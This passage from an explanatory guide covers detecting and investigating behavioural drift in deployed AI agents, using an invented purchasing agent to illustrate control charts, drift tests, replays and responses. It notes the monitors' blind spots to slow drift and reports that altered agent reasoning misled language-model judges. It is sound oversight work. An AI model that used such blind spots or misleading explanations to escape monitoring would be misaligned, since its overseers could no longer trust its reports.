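They also tested an older method that keeps the false discovery rate at 5% on any date fixed in advance. When 50 streams changed and the user stopped at the first alarm, the rate was 62%. A company that checks the results whenever an alarm goes off therefore can't rely on a guarantee for fixed dates.

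The stricter CUSUM threshold is probably the better everyday choice for the purchasing fleet, since the company can tolerate one false alarm a month. The falling threshold is most useful after a shared event such as a model upgrade, when many charts may rise at once.

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with a harder case, in which nobody has listed the signals in advance. A language model proposes patterns in another model's behaviour, such as writing longer recipes in French than in English for certain dishes. The Google DeepMind team retested each pattern that existing methods reported, using 100 new queries per pattern, and estimated false discovery rates from about 40% to 95%. Reserving half of the queries for a formal test brought the rate down to roughly the 10% target, but the methods then found 36% fewer true patterns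 on average.

Part of that loss arises because the usual test must allow for the largest number of patterns the search might try. The team's method, DISCO, allows only for the number the search actually tried. Its standard version keeps the guarantee valid by showing the model that chooses the next pattern only a coarse grade of the evidence so far. DISCO found more true patterns than comparable methods with the same guarantee.

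The purchasing company could use such a search after an alarm to find out what else about the agent has changed. The guarantee holds only if each answer depends on the current question alone, so the search should run on a copy of the agent whose memory resets after every question.

### Testing the monitor with known drift

Before relying on a monitor, the company should check that it detects drift of a known size. It can simulate drift by changing some of the decisions in a past record that people have reviewed. Safety-first choices make up 80% of the total, so on the day when the simulated drift should have raised the price-first share by 2 percentage points, the company changes each safety-first choice to a price-first one with probability 2.5%. It then runs the whole monitor, including the baseline updates, on the altered record, and repeats the test with many random draws and several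 rates of drift.

The slopes should include some below the moving baseline's speed limit, which is 0.05 points a day in the example below. The table shows the delay for a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5, ignoring noise. The moving baseline closes 5% of the gap every day.

| Drift per day | Fixed baseline | Moving baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 points | 15 days | 18 days |
| 0.10 points | 24 days | 37 days |
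| 0.06 points | 35 days | 104 days |
| 0.04 points | 47 days | never |
| 0.02 points | 82 days | never |

A test that used only the fastest slope would make the two monitors look almost equally good.

The company should report the share of missed drifts next to the delay. In *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026), a monitor for prediction models detected 96.2% of changes in each of three scenarios, but the mean delay was 77 observations for abrupt changes, 189 for slow gradual ones and 1,919 for changes that began in one part of the data and expanded. The detection rate alone would hide this 25-fold difference. The mean delay covers only the runs in which a detector succeeded, so a monitor that misses every difficult case can still have a short average delay.

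It also helps to compare the alarm statistic at each size of change with its value when nothing has changed. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) does this for a panel of language models in which a member can turn hostile. The statistic was 0.033 with no change, 0.036 when the hostile period filled a tenth of the data window, 0.074 when it filled a fifth and 0.358 when it filled the whole window. A hostile period shorter than about a tenth of the window can therefore go unnoticed.

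Some test records should contain no added drift. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) includes such a case because its real loan records, from 2008 to 2018, already contain changes in the economy and in lending standards. The company should also include harmless events that look like drift, such as the steel shortage. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) includes both kinds of test in a benchmark for the instructions and tools that agents depend on. Besides 174 generated changes and 107 real ones, the benchmark has pairs with no change and pairs whose wording changes without affecting function.

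The test should also include delays that the statistical method doesn't cause. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) gradually worsened the data for a mental-health classifier until its precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. Monitors that used only the inputs gave no reliable signal. A detector that used the correct answers raised no alarm in the simulation's 20 steps when those answers arrived a month late. If people take a month to judge whether the purchasing agent's exceptions were justified, the test should delay their judgements by a month.

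Changing recorded choices tests the chart but not the whole monitor, because the agent's notes, quotes and stated reasons stay the same. For a more realistic test, the company can each week add a few remarks about saving money to the notes of a spare copy of the agent and check whether the monitor detects the change.

### A perfect score on a large change

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, report a monitor that separated 10 sound agents from 7 drifted ones without error. Their simulated bank has 17 agents connected in a graph that records which agent uses another's output. The monitor converts each agent's written reasoning into a list of numbers and averages these lists over a validation period and over recent work. Its drift measure is

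D = 1 − cosine of the angle between the two averages.

The sound agents scored between about 0.6 and 0.9 times the alarm threshold and the drifted ones between 3.3 and 8.3 times.

The added drift was large. It shifted an average of length 1 sideways by 0.60, turning it by about 31 degrees. For small angles, D grows with the square of the shift, so a shift of 0.06 would add only about 0.002 to D, while the lowest thresholds in the study were around 0.02. The perfect score is therefore no evidence that the monitor would detect the early months of slow drift. The test also used synthetic lists of numbers, and the drift did not increase gradually.

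Luck also helped. The thresholds give each sound agent a 1%, 5% or 10% chance of being falsely flagged per monitoring period, depending on the agent's importance. If the flags are independent, there is only about a 55% chance that none of the ten sound agents is flagged, and the study reports a single random run.

For the most important agents, Narayanan and Nagaraj's monitor compares 500 validation samples with 100 recent ones. A common shortcut sets the threshold by splitting the 500 samples in half and comparing the halves. The variance of the difference is proportional to 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008 in that comparison, but to 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012 in actual use. The resulting threshold was too low, so the monitor flagged about 90% of the sound agents in this group. Drawing random samples of the correct sizes solved the problem. Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that their thresholds may still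 be too low if an agent's recent work is correlated over time.

### What a claim of detection requires

According to Richard and colleagues, before testers claim that drift in a military agent is detectable, they must measure how much the agent varies when nothing has changed, separately for each class of scenario and each state of its memory. This means running the same task many times with the same model version, settings, tools and starting memory. Testers must then show that the monitor detects departures from this normal variation. An overall success rate is not enough, because it can hide severe instability on particular tasks. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that in seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than the variation between runs.

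For the purchasing agent, the company should measure normal variation on easy and hard orders, both when the agent has one month of notes and when it has six. It could then claim, for example, that the monitor detects a rise of 0.02 points a day within 120 days in 95% of test runs, with one false alarm a month across the fleet. The claim would not cover an agent with two years of notes.

### Finding when the drift began

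An alarm shows that the recorded rate has changed, but the record may be wrong. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, a study of birth outcomes, recommends checking the accuracy of the data first. The purchasing company should look for duplicated log entries and wrongly labelled orders, and re-score old transcripts if a language model judge supplied the signal.

When drift is gradual, the usual estimate of its start, the day after the CUSUM was last at zero, is too late, because the CUSUM tends to climb only once the drift exceeds the allowance. For the purchasing agent with k = 0.5, that is day 50. By then the rate is 21%, and the agent has put price first about 100 more times than it would have without the drift. Investigators who searched only from day 50 would miss the edit to the instructions that started the drift on day 1.

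A single date also doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, show how to calculate a set of plausible starting dates after an alarm from any detector. *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (2026) does this without assuming a particular distribution before or after the change. It also cites a proof by Saha and Ramdas that no such set can have an unconditional guarantee if the detector has a bounded average run length, because such a detector sometimes raises an alarm before anything has changed, when the data contain no starting date. The 2026 method still assumes one switch between two distributions, so its dates may also be too late when the drift is gradual.

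The company should list every change made to the agent since its last independent human review, even if that review was several months before the drift's estimated start.

### Swapping one component at a time

Paired replay can show which change matters. The company runs the frozen copy of the old agent and the current agent on the same month of orders, swapping one component at a time. It should swap in both directions, putting each new component into the old agent and each old component into the current one. In this invented example, the old agent puts price first in 20.0% of conflicts and the current one in 24.0%.

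| Component | New component in the old agent | Old component in the current agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | 20.2% | 23.8% |
| Instructions | 20.0% | 24.1% |
| Memory | 22.1% | 20.3% |
| Tools | 20.1% | 22.3% |

With 12,000 orders, each difference has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so the model and the instructions have no clear effect. Adding the new notes to the old agent raises the rate by 2.1 points, and removing them from the current agent lowers it by 3.7. The new tools have almost no effect without the new notes, but removing the tools from the current agent lowers the rate by 1.7 points. This is probably because a new search tool retrieves more of the notes about saving money. If the company had tested the components only in the old agent, it would have missed the tools' effect.

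Richard and colleagues suggest narrowing the cause further by changing the contents of the memory while keeping the tools and surroundings constant, with a run that has no memory as a control. If one note among 1,000 is responsible, the company can find it by removing half of the remaining notes at a time, which takes about ten rounds. This search fails if hundreds of notes each have a small effect. Logs can show which notes the agent read before a decision, but not which one changed it. Recording where each note came from when the agent writes it also helps, though Richard and colleagues say few systems do so.

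Someone still has to read transcripts. The most informative ones come from orders where the current agent puts price first and the frozen copy doesn't. If the two versions' choices have a correlation of 0.7, these make up about 7% of all orders in the example, and a little over half of them reflect the change. The rest are due to chance. In a random sample of the current agent's price-first decisions, only one in six would reflect the change.

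Reviewers should check the offers, certificates and prices before they read the agent's explanation, because a persuasive explanation may mislead them as it has misled language model judges. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which altering an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%.

### Choosing a response

| What the company finds | Response |
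|---|---|
| The evidence is weak or the replays disagree | Replay more orders and read more transcripts |
| The agent's notes explain the change | Restore earlier notes and add back the facts that people have checked |
| A new model, instruction or tool explains it | Roll back that component |
| The cause is unknown and an unsafe part could injure someone | Suspend the agent's authority over those orders |
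| The new choices are better, or follow from an approved rule | Approve the change and record its measured effect |

The company can act before it has a full explanation. Narayanan and Nagaraj use two stages. When drift exceeds the threshold by up to 50%, a person reviews a sample of the agent's reasoning while the agent keeps working. If drift goes further, or the review takes longer than a set limit of 2 to 14 days, the system suspends the agent and every agent that depends on its output. In their simulation, one agent's failure blocked six others. Because suspending one agent can stop several others, the company could first require a manager's approval for orders that involve brake parts and let the agent continue to buy staplers.

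Deleting a bad note is not enough to restore an agent's memory. Richard and colleagues point out that the note's influence can survive in summaries, in copies held by other agents and in decisions that relied on it. Returning to an old snapshot removes more of this influence, but it also discards everything the agent has learned since, such as the news that a supplier failed an inspection.

Approving a new baseline needs the same care. Narayanan and Nagaraj suspend an agent whenever its underlying model changes, discard the old baseline and build a new one from the new model's behaviour. People must review at least 10% of that behaviour. Unless someone also compares the new agent with the old one, drift could become part of the new baseline.

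The speed of the investigation also matters. In the English hospital system, the regulator typically finished its investigation nine months after the alert, and in that time the purchasing agent's rate would rise by another 5.4 points. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026), which tested automatic responses to drift in an image classifier, found that detection and recovery were both about a quarter slower for a slow change than for a sudden one. The paper also tested changes that come and go, because a system that retrains at every alarm can keep reacting to the same temporary condition.

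After any response, the company has to check whether it worked, because the rate may fall even if it didn't. Alarms tend to go off when chance has pushed a rate unusually high, so the next figures are often lower. At the English hospitals that received an alert, average monthly deaths in the affected group fell from 3.8 in the three months up to the alert to 2.5 in the next three. Most of that fall came before the letters could have had any effect, because they arrived about three months after the alert. Cecil and colleagues suggest that chance may explain part of the fall, and that some hospitals may have noticed the problem themselves.

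The company should therefore judge a repair only on decisions made after it, and compare them with the anchor. A company with a fleet of agents can run a better test. If twenty agents have drifted for the same reason and the orders at stake are not dangerous, it can restore the notes of ten chosen at random and wait two weeks before restoring the rest. If the rate falls equally in both groups during those two weeks, the notes were probably not the cause.
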